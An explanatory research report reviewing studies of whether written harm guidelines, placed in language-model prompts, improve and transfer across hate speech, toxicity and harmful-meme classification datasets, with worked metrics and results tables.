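# Do written harm guidelines transfer across datasets when language models classify content with few examples?

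## What harm guidelines, datasets and transfer mean here

A harm guideline is a set of written instructions for deciding which online content counts as harmful. Social media companies write guidelines for their moderators, and researchers write them for the people who label a dataset, which is a collection of texts or images with a judgement attached to each item. Researchers can also put the instructions into a large language model's input, add a post and get a label back, with no further training. If this worked everywhere, a small forum with unusual rules, or a community whose language has hardly any labelled posts, would only need to write down what it objects to. This report asks whether guidelines transfer, meaning whether instructions that help a model label one dataset still help when the posts, platform, language or culture change.

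Guidelines range from a definition, which explains a concept such as hate speech in one or two sentences, to a long set of rules with exceptions. A policy is a platform's or community's own rules on permitted content, whether or not anyone gives them to a model.

### One post, from rule to label to prompt

An invented post about people from a fictional place might read, "People who move here from Norland are always late. Typical." The remark is mild, which makes it a useful example, since most people can recognise a death threat without a guideline.

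To build a hate speech dataset, a research team gathers thousands of posts, often by searching for particular words, and writes rules for labelling them. Suppose one rule counts negative stereotypes about immigrants as hate speech. Three annotators label the Norland post using these rules. Two choose "hate speech", the third reads it as only a complaint about punctuality, and the team records the majority's label. Later, another researcher gives a model the same rules and post and asks for a label. If the model answers "not hate speech", the researcher counts an error, although one of the three annotators gave the same answer.

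A finished dataset usually doesn't record which rule led to each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) describes ordinary annotation as a function from a post to one or more classes, where the annotator consults the rules but records only the class. The paper tests an alternative in which annotators pick the rule that applies, without knowing the classes, and a fixed table converts rules into classes. Four annotators, working in two pairs, annotated 200 sentences for a task on subjectivity with twelve rules. The pair who recorded only classes reported that they relied increasingly on their own criteria and consulted the rules mainly for hard sentences. The pair who picked rules reached agreement scores of 46 and 58 on the resulting classes in the two batches (100 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), but only 29 and 39 on which rules applied. This evidence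 is limited because the study had only four annotators and didn't cover hate speech. Still, it is a reason to treat a published guideline as an imperfect record of how the labels were produced, and a model that followed the text to the letter would not necessarily reproduce them.

How closely labels match a written guideline depends partly on what the annotators were asked to do. Ruggeri and colleagues credit Röttger and colleagues (2022) with distinguishing two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, all annotators apply the same rules, so a disagreement means that someone misread a rule or that the rule is unclear. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their personal views, and disagreements reflect differences between people. Under the descriptive approach, the two-to-one vote on the Norland post contains no mistake, and no written rule explains it. A guideline in a model's input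 is therefore much more likely to match prescriptive labels.

### The same word, different lines

*Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compares the definitions used in six English datasets. Waseem and Hovy (2016) listed eleven criteria for hate speech, including that a post uses a racial or sexist slur, "criticizes a minority (without a well founded argument)", or negatively stereotypes a minority. If Norlanders are a minority, the Norland post is hate speech under these criteria. Davidson and colleagues (2017) defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group, or aims to derogate, humiliate or insult its members, and deliberately excluded much language that is merely offensive. The post probably doesn't meet that definition, though an annotator could argue that it does. It would count as hate speech in HatEval, a 2019 dataset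 about immigrants and women, because the criteria there include associating people's origin with laziness or other vices.

The label "offensive" covers a different range of content. OLID, a widely used English dataset with that label, emphasizes direct profanity and insults, according to Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*. It also has a category for offensive posts with no particular target. Swearing at a late bus fits this idea of offence better than the polite sneer at Norlanders does.

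The boundary of "toxic" is hard to find. Fortuna and colleagues looked for the definitions behind a large set of Wikipedia comments, released for a competition on the website Kaggle, and found only a list of label names: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. They assumed the other labels were kinds of toxicity, but 317 obscene comments, 301 insults and 22 threats lacked the label "toxic". Anyone who wants to test a model on this dataset with a written definition of "toxic" has to borrow or invent one.

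Fortuna and colleagues also compared the labelled posts by averaging numerical representations of their words. In their review of the field, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, Yin and Zubiaga (2021) highlight the finding that Davidson's "hate speech" was far from the hate speech, racism and sexism in the Waseem dataset, but fairly close to HatEval's "hate speech" and Kaggle's "identity hate". A shared label is therefore weak evidence that two datasets cover the same concept. Researchers can also break definitions into elements, such as the target and the kind of attack. Differences between national laws add further variation.

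### Prompts, examples and fine-tuning

A prompt is the text that a model receives. In zero-shot prompting, it contains the task, perhaps a guideline, and the post to label. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of posts with their labels, for instance "The bakery run by the Norland family is excellent", labelled "not hate speech". Neither method changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets, so everything the researcher wants to convey about the dataset has to fit in the prompt. The rest comes from what the model learned in training.

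Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason before it gives a label. For the Norland post, a model might write that the post names a group by its origin and attributes a fault to all its members, and then label it. *HateCOT* (Nghiem and Daumé, 2024) put each dataset's definitions in the prompt and compared direct answers with answers that followed an explanation. Explanations raised the scores of off-the-shelf Llama 2 models on HateCheck, a set of sentences written to test hate speech detectors, and on HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab. They lowered the scores on a dataset of covert hate, which is expressed through irony or implication.

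Fine-tuning is further training on labelled posts, which changes the model's weights. It needs more data than a prompt can usually hold. When Nghiem and Daumé fine-tuned their models on 64 or fewer posts per class, the models sometimes performed worse than without fine-tuning, and steady gains appeared only at 128 per class.

### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy, the share of posts that get the right label, is easy to understand but misleading when harmful posts are rare. For example, if 10 of 100 posts are hateful and Model A flags 12 posts, 6 of them correctly, it misses 4 hateful posts and wrongly flags 6 harmless ones. The other 90 labels are right, so its accuracy is 0.90. Model B flags nothing, so it misses all 10 hateful posts, but its accuracy is also 0.90.

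F1 separates the two. For any one class, precision is the share of the model's positive calls that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either part is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the hateful class, Model A has a precision of 6/12 = 0.50 and a recall of 6/10 = 0.60, so its F1 is about 0.55. For the harmless class, its precision is 84/88 and its recall is 84/90, so its F1 is about 0.94. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the per-class F1 scores, which is about 0.74 for Model A. Model B scores 0 on the hateful class and 0.95 on the harmless one, for a macro-F1 of 0.47. Macro-F1 counts the rare class as much as the common one, so ignoring the rare class lowers the score substantially.

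A guideline can change a model's decisions while barely changing its accuracy. In the bachelor's thesis *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) ran two models on 3,728 HateCheck sentences, placing seven definitions in turn into one fixed prompt template and keeping the original labels. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. However, it wrongly flagged 368 of the 1,165 harmless sentences with a definition modelled on Reddit's policy, and 544 with one modelled on Croatian criminal law. The Croatian definition had the opposite effect on the other model, Qwen 2.5, which gave its fewest false alarms, 249, but missed 469 hateful sentences. Llama missed 53 with the same definition. The direction of the effect could not have been predicted from the definition's text alone.

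### Why trained classifiers disappointed

Written guidelines looked attractive partly because the older method had a known weakness. Researchers trained a classifier on one labelled dataset and tested it on posts held back from the same dataset. From 2018 onwards, several researchers also tested such classifiers on other datasets, and the scores fell. In the studies that Yin and Zubiaga review, one neural network that had led the field lost more than 30 points of macro-F1. Classifiers built on BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers usually fine-tune for such tasks, lost between 2 and 30 points across four datasets. Some of the drop came from inflated original scores rather than a failure to transfer, because the developers of one celebrated classifier had extracted features from the training and test posts together.

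Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021), in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models...*, made the broadest of these early comparisons. They standardised the labels of nine public English datasets and trained four types of classifier on them. Classifiers trained on broad categories such as "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" generalised better to other datasets than those trained on "hate speech". They then used 1,698 classifiers to work out which features predict success on a new dataset. A classifier had to do well on its original dataset, but the categories in both datasets and the share of unfamiliar vocabulary mattered just as much. A classifier can therefore fail on a new dataset because the label means something different or because people use different words, and a written guideline addresses only the difference in meaning.

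The problem persists in newer tests. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, where it reached a macro-F1 of 0.795. It reached only 0.431 on the English part of MLMA, a dataset whose creators had searched for words about identity. The score fell by a further 0.065 on MLMA's French posts and 0.177 on its Arabic posts, so in this test the change of dataset lowered performance more than the change of language. Ren and colleagues attribute the English drop mainly to differences in annotation standards. They may well be right, but the design cannot isolate that cause. To make the labels comparable, they counted every MLMA post as offensive unless its only label was "normal", which left 88% of the English test posts in the offensive class. A rule that called every post offensive would have scored about 0.47 on that test, more than the trained classifier did. The 0.364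 drop therefore combines the effects of a different idea of offence, new topics, a very different class balance and a rough translation between labels.

*Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) compares trained and prompted models. It tests BERT classifiers trained on one of three datasets, Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain, on each of the other two. The measure is ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful post gets a higher hate score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. BERT averaged 0.672 on the unfamiliar dataset. Llama 3, prompted with ten wordings of the question and two example posts from outside all three datasets, averaged 0.874. The prompted model's size or quality matters a great deal, since one with 1 billion parameters scored only 0.654. The three datasets are older than Llama 3 and may have been in its training data. Shubeli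 and colleagues also tested a different model, whose training data are public, on a further dataset after removing the texts that overlapped with those data, and it still scored 0.870.

This is good evidence that prompting a capable model works better than moving a small trained classifier to a new dataset. It is not yet evidence about guidelines, because ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks posts, regardless of where it sets the threshold for calling a post hateful. On HateXplain, Llama 3 ranked posts well, with a ROC AUC of 0.877. But among the posts on which it was at least 85% confident, its label differed from the dataset's in 35% of cases, and in 99% of those the model called the post hateful and the dataset did not. Some of the mismatch may come from Shubeli and colleagues' decision to count posts without a majority label as not hateful. Even so, a model that ranks posts well but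 sets its threshold badly has the kind of fault a guideline might correct.

### Three things that might transfer

"Do guidelines transfer?" can mean several things, and the evidence for one is often beside the point for another.

Guideline text transfers if the same wording also improves a model's labels on another dataset. For example, a researcher might copy a rule about stereotypes of immigrants, unchanged, into a prompt for another forum and find that the model's labels match that forum's annotators better than they did without the rule.

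The procedure for writing guidelines can transfer even when the text does not. Teams commonly draft rules, try them on posts, discuss the borderline cases and revise. Repeating those steps on a second forum might produce guidelines with a different rule about stereotypes, or no such rule. If each set of guidelines helps on the forum its team wrote it for, the procedure has transferred even though the wording has not.

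Labelled examples transfer if posts from one dataset help to label another, whether as few-shot examples in a prompt or as training data. The failures of BERT and its predecessors were failures of this kind of transfer. They show that a model trained on thousands of examples learns a dataset's vocabulary and topics along with its idea of harm. They do not show whether a written rule would transfer, because a word like "stereotype" is not tied to any platform's slang.

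### Guideline gain and transfer loss

Two differences make these questions measurable. Let $S(D, g)$ be a model's score, for instance its macro-F1, on dataset $D$ with guideline $g$ in the prompt, and let $S(D, \varnothing)$ be the same model's score with no guideline. The guideline gain is

$$\text{gain}(D, g) = S(D, g) - S(D, \varnothing)$$

Now let $g_D$ be the guideline that belongs to dataset $D$, and $g_E$ one written for another dataset, $E$. The transfer loss is

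$$\text{loss}(D, g_E) = S(D, g_D) - S(D, g_E)$$

When the guidelines are short definitions, $g_D$ is the dataset's own definition and $g_E$ is one swapped in from another dataset. Suppose a model scores 0.70 on the Norland forum data with no guideline, 0.78 with the forum's own guideline and 0.75 with another dataset's. The forum's guideline raises the score by 0.08 and the other raises it by 0.05, so the transfer loss is 0.03. The loss always equals the difference between the two gains because the score without a guideline cancels out.

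For that reason, a transfer loss means little by itself. A model that scores 0.70 under all three conditions has a loss of zero because neither text had any effect. The loss can also be negative if a dataset's published definition is vague and a borrowed one happens to describe its labels better. The Kaggle comments came with no definition, so the loss cannot be calculated for them.

Ren and colleagues' drop of 0.364 is also a difference between two scores, but it doesn't measure transfer loss. They subtracted a score on one dataset from a score on another, so the test posts changed too. Transfer loss keeps the model and the test posts fixed and changes only the text of the guideline. The rest of the prompt also has to stay fixed, as it did in Dragomir's template, because small changes in wording can shift the score by themselves. Averaging over several phrasings, as Shubeli and colleagues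 did with ten, also helps guard against this.

A model can also lose little performance on new datasets and still score poorly. *xList-Hate* (2026) compares fine-tuned classifiers with a checklist method, both trained on one dataset and tested on several. When trained on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, the checklist models mostly kept a larger share of their original ROC AUC on other datasets than the fine-tuned classifiers did, but the fine-tuned classifiers still scored higher.

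## The case for writing a new short guideline for each context

Datasets define harm differently, so a single guideline is unlikely to match them all. One response is to write a new guideline for each dataset and leave the model unchanged. The wording of each guideline may be useless elsewhere, but this approach relies only on the transfer of the writing method and the model's ability to follow new guidelines.

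One detailed test of this view uses memes, which combine an image with a caption. *MemeMind* (2025), which introduces a large meme dataset, lists inconsistent classification standards among the main weaknesses of earlier datasets and attributes them to varied sources and annotators' different cultural and social backgrounds. Pan, Luu and Wu (2025) start from the same problem in *Detecting Harmful Memes with Decoupled Understanding and Guided CoT Reasoning*. They argue that people who run a platform can often state what it allows, that such statements often already exist because annotators needed them, and that a model that can read these statements shouldn't need thousands of labelled memes to learn the same rules. Their system is U-CoT+ (unimodal guided chain-of-thought).

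### Turning a meme into text

Suppose a meme shows a man in Norland's national dress beside a stopped clock, with the caption "Right on time". Neither the picture nor the caption is insulting by itself. To see the insult, a viewer has to notice that the man is a Norlander, recall the stereotype that Norlanders are late, and connect the two. U-CoT+ splits this work into two stages, with one model describing the meme and another judging it.

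The first stage uses a small multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text. Pan and colleagues tried LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen2-VL, both with 7 billion parameters. When asked only to describe a picture, such open models tend to write "a person" and leave out race, gender or disability, which Pan and colleagues attribute to safety training. That omission would remove the point of the Norland meme. U-CoT+ therefore uses a series of narrow questions. The model gives a general description and reports whether the image shows any people. If it does, further questions cover their gender, perceived race, appearance, any disability and whether they are famous. A text-only model then merges the answers into one description and removes the warnings and padding.

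The second stage never uses the image. A text-only model with 7 to 14 billion parameters receives the description, the guideline and an instruction to reason step by step:

$$(\text{label}, \text{reasoning}) = \text{LLM}(m, g, p)$$

Here $m$ is the description of the meme, $g$ is the guideline and $p$ is the instruction to reason. In principle, moving to a new platform requires replacing only $g$.

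Pan and colleagues also adapted the first stage to each dataset. For hateful memes from Facebook, they asked whether the image showed Adolf Hitler or Anne Frank. For political memes, they asked about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and several other politicians, and for memes about women, they asked about sexual content and body size. On two datasets, they also added reasoning steps before the final judgement. With the Facebook memes, for instance, the model first names any protected groups involved and then lists common hateful stereotypes about them. Each new context therefore needs a guideline, a set of questions and sometimes a custom workflow, which is still much less work than labelling thousands of memes. Part of the improvement on the two datasets with added reasoning steps may come from those steps and not from the rules.

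### Writing the rules

To write a guideline, the writers first study the dataset's published definition and annotation instructions, along with representative memes. They then summarise this as an ordered list of rules, try the rules on sample memes and revise them. Pan and colleagues argue that this takes few resources because it requires common sense, which most people have, rather than expert knowledge.

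Five principles guide what goes into the list. The first is to cover implicit harm. Small models already detect slurs and open abuse, but many harmful memes use neutral words and innocent pictures, so the guideline includes an instruction to consider what a meme implies. The Norland clock would need this rule. The second concerns tone and intent. Models tend to interpret any meme as good-humoured unless prompted otherwise, and the guideline for one set of election memes calls for a reading "without presuming the nature of tone or intent as humorous or lighthearted".

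The third principle is to break a broad label into a fine-grained taxonomy of kinds of target or kinds of harm. Deciding whether a meme contains body shaming, objectification or a threat of violence is easier than deciding whether it is "harmful". The fourth is to describe patterns that recur in the dataset's harmful memes. The guideline for HarMeme, a dataset about the COVID-19 pandemic, includes parodies that portray Biden as "childlike, juvenile, forgetful or disconnected". The paper calls its guidelines "human-crafted", but writers can ask a language model to suggest more patterns, and for the Facebook memes the system generates patterns automatically for each group it identifies.

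Exceptions, the fifth principle, describe content that the model should label harmless. They matter because the rules about implicit harm and tone both make the model more likely to flag content. The Facebook guideline excludes attacks on animals and tells the model to "avoid overinterpreting" captions that merely describe the picture. The guideline for MAMI, a dataset of misogynistic memes, exempts most jokes about couples, as well as comparisons between men and women on everyday subjects such as hobbies.

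Pan and colleagues acknowledge that exceptions usually reflect the biases and peculiarities of the original annotation. A guideline written this way describes how one group of annotators labelled one dataset, and benchmark scores measure agreement with those labels. It also makes the method less clearly zero-shot, because the people who wrote the prompt had studied examples from the dataset, even though the prompt contains no labelled memes.

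The finished guidelines would sometimes give opposite answers about the same content. One HarMeme image jokes that Trump will tweet the virus away. The guided model called it harmful, in agreement with the dataset, because the HarMeme guideline counts mockery that damages a politician's public image. The Facebook guideline mainly covers protected groups such as women, Muslims and disabled people, so the same joke would probably be judged harmless under it. The guideline for PrideMM, a dataset about LGBTQ+ pride, even counts jokes about companies' insincere support for pride as harmful to the companies' image. A merged guideline would need a note saying which rules apply to which dataset, which would amount to keeping the guidelines separate. This is probably the best argument for writing a new guideline for each context, and it doesn't depend on any benchmark score.

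### Results against other systems

The table gives percentage accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B, an open text-only model with 14 billion parameters. Both Qwen columns use text descriptions and step-by-step reasoning, so the difference between them is the guideline gain, except on two datasets, where it also reflects extra reasoning steps. FHM is the Facebook dataset. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from July 2024, labelled the memes directly from a zero-shot prompt.

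| Dataset | Subject | Qwen2.5, no guideline | Qwen2.5, guideline | Gain | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHM | Attacks on protected groups | 70.1 | 72.5 | 2.4 | 67.6 |
| HarMeme | COVID-19 | 59.6 | 83.6 | 24.0 | 70.9 |
| Harm-P | US politics | 60.0 | 65.4 | 5.4 | 65.4 |
| MultiOFF | 2016 US election | 64.4 | 69.1 | 4.7 | 65.8 |
| MAMI | Misogyny | 76.4 | 79.9 | 3.5 | 77.4 |
| PrideMM | LGBTQ+ pride | 66.5 | 71.6 | 5.1 | 72.4 |

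The guideline raised the score on all six datasets, by 2 to 6 points on each except HarMeme, whose labels follow unusual criteria. The guided model's macro-F1 scores are all within two points of its accuracies, so it wasn't succeeding by ignoring the rarer class. It beat GPT-4o-mini on four datasets, tied on Harm-P and lost narrowly on PrideMM. GPT-4o-mini is an old model by now, so this doesn't show that guided small models would keep up with the best current ones.

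These scores are also somewhat optimistic because, for each dataset, the main results use whichever image model led to the best score. For MAMI, the main results give Qwen2.5-14B's guided accuracy as 79.9%, but the paper's full results list it as 76.1% with descriptions from Qwen2-VL and 76.9% with descriptions from LLaVA. On the lower figures, the guideline gain is 1.0 or 0.5 points, and GPT-4o-mini is slightly ahead.

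The guideline accounts for only part of the improvement. On FHM, Qwen2-VL scored 64.2% when it judged the images itself. Passing its descriptions to the larger text-only model raised accuracy to 70.1%, and adding the guideline raised it to 72.5%, so 5.9 of the 8.3 points came without the guideline. Better descriptions did not reliably help. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write them, Qwen2.5-14B's guided accuracy rose by half a point on FHM but fell by almost 9 points on MultiOFF. They conclude that the small models' ability to interpret images is not the main bottleneck. That seems reasonable, although the comparison favored the small models because the main results kept only the better of the two.

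The comparison with fine-tuned systems is more mixed. IntMeme, which trains classifiers on memes and machine-written interpretations of them, scored 71.5% on FHM and 72.4% on MAMI, below the guided model on both. MemeCLIP, another trained classifier, scored 76.1% on PrideMM, 4.5 points above the guided model. Trained systems have also continued to improve. *SGoT-R1* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an 8.9% improvement on FHM over the previous best models, using a model trained to combine the reasoning of several imagined social media users.

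The results on Harm-P are the hardest to reconcile with this view. Fine-tuned systems exceed 90% there, and CapAlign reaches 93.8%, against 65.4% for the guided model. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to the subjective and varied notion of harm in Harm-P, which covers damage to any person, organisation or community, including damage to public image. But a trained classifier could not score above 90% if the labels were mostly noise, so it must have found regularities that are missing from the guideline. Perhaps the annotators drew a consistent line that is hard to put into words, in which case the premise that people can state the line in plain language fails for Harm-P. Or perhaps harmful and harmless memes in this dataset differ in superficial ways, such as their source or layout, in which case the classifier's score is weak evidence that it can detect harm, and the guideline is no worse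 for omitting the pattern.

The seventh benchmark is *GOAT-Bench* (2024), which tests multimodal models on several kinds of abusive meme. Pan and colleagues used four of its tasks and compared their results with published scores for GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model from 2023. With guidelines, Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.7 points higher than GPT-4V on harmfulness and 1.5 points lower on misogyny. The two models scored within half a point of each other on hatefulness and offensiveness.

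### Rewording the rules

A guideline might work only because its writers happened to choose wording that suits a particular model. To check this, Pan and colleagues altered the finished guidelines in three ways. They had GPT-4o rephrase each rule, they shuffled the rules and the patterns within them, and they changed the content by revising, adding or removing rules or by substituting a summary written by GPT-4o.

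For Mistral-12B, the other main text-only model, the altered guidelines kept most of the benefit. They raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points on FHM, compared with 5.7 for the original wording, and by 6.5 on PrideMM, compared with 6.3. Qwen2.5-14B was more sensitive to the changes, with a smaller average gain than under the original wording on all six datasets, though still a positive one. On MultiOFF, the gain fell from 4.7 points to 0.5.

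The dramatic MultiOFF result comes from a tiny dataset. The reported percentages fit a test set of 149 memes, so the original gain amounts to seven memes and the reduced gain to less than one. On the larger datasets, the tests are fairly good evidence that the content of the rules matters more than their exact wording. But averages can hide a single version that performs badly, and Pan and colleagues note that scores fluctuated, especially on MultiOFF and Harm-P.

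Pan and colleagues also tried replacing their own guidelines in the prompt with rules for recognising harm that GPT-4o had written from the start. These rules, called "insights", came from LoReHM, a system described in *Towards Low-Resource Harmful Meme Detection with LMM Agents* (2024). LoReHM finds labelled memes that resemble the new one and uses a majority vote of their labels as a preliminary assessment. A large multimodal model then makes the final judgement using that assessment and the insights. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with using no guideline.

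| Model and dataset | Human-crafted guideline, average of altered versions | LoReHM's machine-written insights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, FHM | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarMeme | +22.1 | +7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MAMI | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| Mistral-12B, FHM | +4.2 | −1.4 |
| Mistral-12B, HarMeme | +14.8 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-12B, MAMI | +2.2 | −5.5 |

The human-crafted guidelines did better than the machine-written insights in every row, and on MAMI the insights made Mistral-12B clearly worse. Pan and colleagues describe the insights as too general, too wordy and not specific enough to the context. This fits their case for specific rules, but the comparison also changes other things. LoReHM's insights were meant for much larger models, LLaVA-34B and GPT-4o, which could see the image and had a preliminary label to work from. In that setting, LoReHM with GPT-4o scored 83.0% on MAMI, higher than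 U-CoT+, although it scored lower on FHM and HarMeme.

The result therefore doesn't show that language models write bad guidelines. GPT-4o rephrased or summarised some of the human-crafted guidelines, and on average these versions still helped. A fairer test would give a language model the five principles and the same dataset papers, and ask it to write a guideline for a small text-only model. Pan and colleagues suggest automatic guideline writing as future work. They also found their guidelines generally more effective than putting four to ten labelled examples in the prompt.

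### Where guidelines did not help

The main results are for the best pairing of an image model with a text-only model. Results are less consistent across all eight pairings tested on each dataset, which combine two image models with four text-only models.

On Harm-P, adding the guideline lowered macro-F1 in five of the eight pairings. Two of the drops were negligible (under 0.2 points), but Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters lost 5.3 points with LLaVA's descriptions and 2.6 with Qwen2-VL's. With LLaVA's descriptions, all four text-only models scored lower when given the guideline, some only slightly. The 5.4-point gain in the main results came from the most favourable pairing, Qwen2.5-14B with Qwen2-VL's descriptions.

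On MultiOFF, seven of the eight pairings improved with the guideline. The exception was Mistral-12B with Qwen2-VL's descriptions, where accuracy fell from 65.1% to 59.1%. With the same descriptions and guideline, Qwen2.5-14B rose from 53.7% to 63.1%. Mistral's drop amounts to only nine of the 149 memes and could be partly chance, but the split between the models resembles the pattern in Dragomir's experiment, where one definition pushed two models in opposite directions. A guideline that suits one model may not suit another, even on the dataset it was written for.

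Mistral-12B also gained nothing from guidelines on two GOAT-Bench tasks. Its best accuracy fell from 75.5% to 75.1% on misogyny and from 63.5% to 61.1% on offensiveness. On harmfulness it rose from 61.5% to 70.8%, so the model could use written rules. Its unguided score on misogyny was already fairly high, which may have left little room for improvement, but that doesn't explain the result on offensiveness, where its unguided score was much lower.

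### How guided models go wrong

U-CoT+ produces written reasoning, so its developers, Pan and colleagues, could look for the point where a judgement went wrong. They examined thirty randomly chosen errors from each of FHM, Harm-P and PrideMM. A model's stated reasons are not always the real cause of its answer, so their error categories are plausible but unconfirmed explanations.

The cases where the guideline helped also help to explain why it failed elsewhere. One FHM meme pairs a man of Middle Eastern appearance with a caption that mentions a plane. Without a guideline, the model interpreted the caption as saying that he owned a plane, and connected it with a stereotype about wealth. With the guideline, the rule about implicit harm led the model to a more harmful reading. It identified an allusion to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and classified the meme as hateful, which matched the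 dataset's label.

The same habit leads to what Pan and colleagues call excessive censorship. A guided model may treat parody of a political debate as an attempt to trivialise serious issues. It also flagged a PrideMM meme with a pun on "Trans Continental", which the dataset labels harmless, on the grounds that the joke made it seem absurd for a transgender person to build a railway. An exception for harmless wordplay might fix this case, but it could also cover puns that the annotators considered harmful, so the writers need to test each exception on both harmless and harmful memes.

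A target mismatch happens when the model misidentifies who a meme is about. The guideline for PrideMM has different rules for attacks on the LGBTQ+ community, on individuals and on organisations, so the model has to identify the target before it applies them. One meme in the dataset is labelled harmful to Biden, but the model identified the LGBTQ+ community as the target, found no attack on that community and classified the meme as harmless. It followed the rules for the wrong target. A guideline with no division by target would avoid this mistake, but it would lose the narrower questions that the taxonomy was supposed to provide.

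Blind spots are harms that the guideline doesn't mention. The PrideMM dataset labels one meme harmful because of what it implies about vegans. The guideline focuses on LGBTQ+ issues, and the model did not extend its reasoning to another group. Pan and colleagues found that models tend not to reason beyond the rules they are given. A human moderator with the same rules would probably notice the gap and ask about it.

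Writing for a narrow context creates blind spots. A short guideline that names the usual targets helps with most of a dataset but may draw the model's attention away from the rest. The FHM guideline partly addresses this by adding "other similarly vulnerable communities" to its list of protected groups. However, the model must then decide which communities qualify, and reducing its discretion was one reason for writing specific rules. The risk would also grow after deployment, since new targets and jokes appear while the guideline stays the same. Its owners can revise it without retraining anything, which is an advantage over a classifier, but they first have to find out about the missed memes.

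### What carried over from one dataset to the next

Pan and colleagues claim that their procedure and principles transfer, but they do not claim that the guideline for MAMI would work on PrideMM. They describe each use of the procedure on a new dataset as a test of whether U-CoT+ works across contexts, and they conclude that the writing process generalises well.

The results moderately support this claim, since the same five principles produced useful guidelines for racism, misogyny, election memes and pandemic memes. However, the datasets were not independent tests, because the team developed the principles by studying the definitions, annotation instructions and examples in these datasets' own papers. The same people also wrote every guideline, so their skill may account for some of the success, and a platform's staff might follow the same three steps and produce worse guidelines.

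The experiments do not show whether the guideline text itself transfers. Six guidelines and six datasets make thirty-six combinations, and the paper reports only the six that pair a guideline with its own dataset. Calculating transfer loss would require the other thirty. Some guidelines might transfer well. Harm-P follows HarMeme's annotation procedure, and both contain many memes about American politicians, so swapping their guidelines would be a natural first experiment. It would show whether the rules for one dataset capture a general idea of political harm or only the particulars of that dataset.

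GOAT-Bench almost certainly doesn't fill this gap, even though it is a separate benchmark with its own tasks. Its hateful memes come from FHM and its misogynistic memes from MAMI, and Pan and colleagues describe the whole benchmark as a selection from the datasets they had already used. They don't print a separate guideline for it, and the project's code repository (under the account panFJCharlotte98) gives download instructions for the other six datasets but not for GOAT-Bench. Most likely, they reused the guideline for whichever dataset supplied each task's memes. If so, GOAT-Bench tested the same guidelines on another selection of memes from the same datasets, and the number of independent datasets is six, not seven.

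Some rules appear in more than one guideline. The FHM and PrideMM guidelines contain nearly the same warning about implicit harm and almost the same exception for captions that neutrally describe the picture. The HarMeme and Harm-P guidelines share a rule about portrayals of Biden as childlike or forgetful. The effect of these shared rules is unknown, because the experiments add or remove whole guidelines and the results for altered versions appear only as averages. Testing one shared rule at a time would show whether writers can reuse rules or have to start afresh for every context.

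A stronger test of the procedure would need a second team and a dataset that played no part in shaping the principles. Pan and colleagues plan to extend their work to memes in languages such as Mandarin and Hindi. The common sense they expect of any guideline writer would need to include knowledge of local politics, slang and history for those memes.

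## The case that the model's own idea of harm sets the limit

Writing a new guideline for each context only helps if the model applies it. Language models learn from a great deal of text about toxicity, hate speech and moderation, and later training on human ratings also shapes their answers. One view holds that this training gives a model its own concept of harm, which a prompt can only partly change. If so, a guideline works best when it describes roughly what the model would have flagged anyway. When it describes something different, better wording can't fully bring the model's labels into line with it.

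Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested this view in detail on harmful content. They also swapped definitions between datasets, which Pan and colleagues' meme experiments did not do. Their plain-language account, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), uses the remark "you are awful at this" as an example. The remark may be toxic in an online game because it insults another player, but it may not count under a hate speech definition because it doesn't attack anyone's identity. A model that always applied the same concept of harm would get one of these cases wrong.

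The idea predates their paper. *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) measured how closely models' answers with examples in the prompt resembled their zero-shot answers when recognising emotions in text. Larger models stayed closer to their zero-shot answers than smaller ones did. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (2024) added moral judgements and found that step-by-step reasoning left scores at the same low level.

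### Nine models, five datasets

The nine models range from Mistral 7B to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. All but GPT-4o-mini have weights that anyone can download. The five main datasets are Davidson's Twitter posts, OLID, the Kaggle comments, GameTox (chat from online games) and reader comments from Fox News. Each model labelled 1,000 random items from each dataset, answering yes or no and stating its confidence from 0 to 100.

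The zero-shot prompt only named the concept. Other prompts added the dataset's own definition, four labelled examples, or both. Six more used swapped definitions, five from the main datasets and one from CONDA, another collection of game chat. The last two prompts came from DSPy, a program that searches for the examples that most improve accuracy.

Giving models each dataset's own definition of harm raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%, a gain of 1.7 points in the paper's table of all nine models. The paper's text gives 2.2 points, which matches the average for the six models in its regressions, so 1.7 is the better summary. Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.4 points, while Qwen 2.5 lost 1.1. Four examples without the definition raised the average to 81.5%, and adding the definition to them brought it to 81.6%. The DSPy prompts did no better, which makes it less likely that poorly written prompts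 were the main problem.

The definitions seem to have moved the models' thresholds without improving their ranking of posts. Average ROC AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell from 0.868 to 0.864. Without Mistral 7B, which had an unusually large drop, it would have risen by 0.004. A better threshold would still help, since Llama 3's main fault on HateXplain in Shubeli and colleagues' experiment was flagging too many posts.

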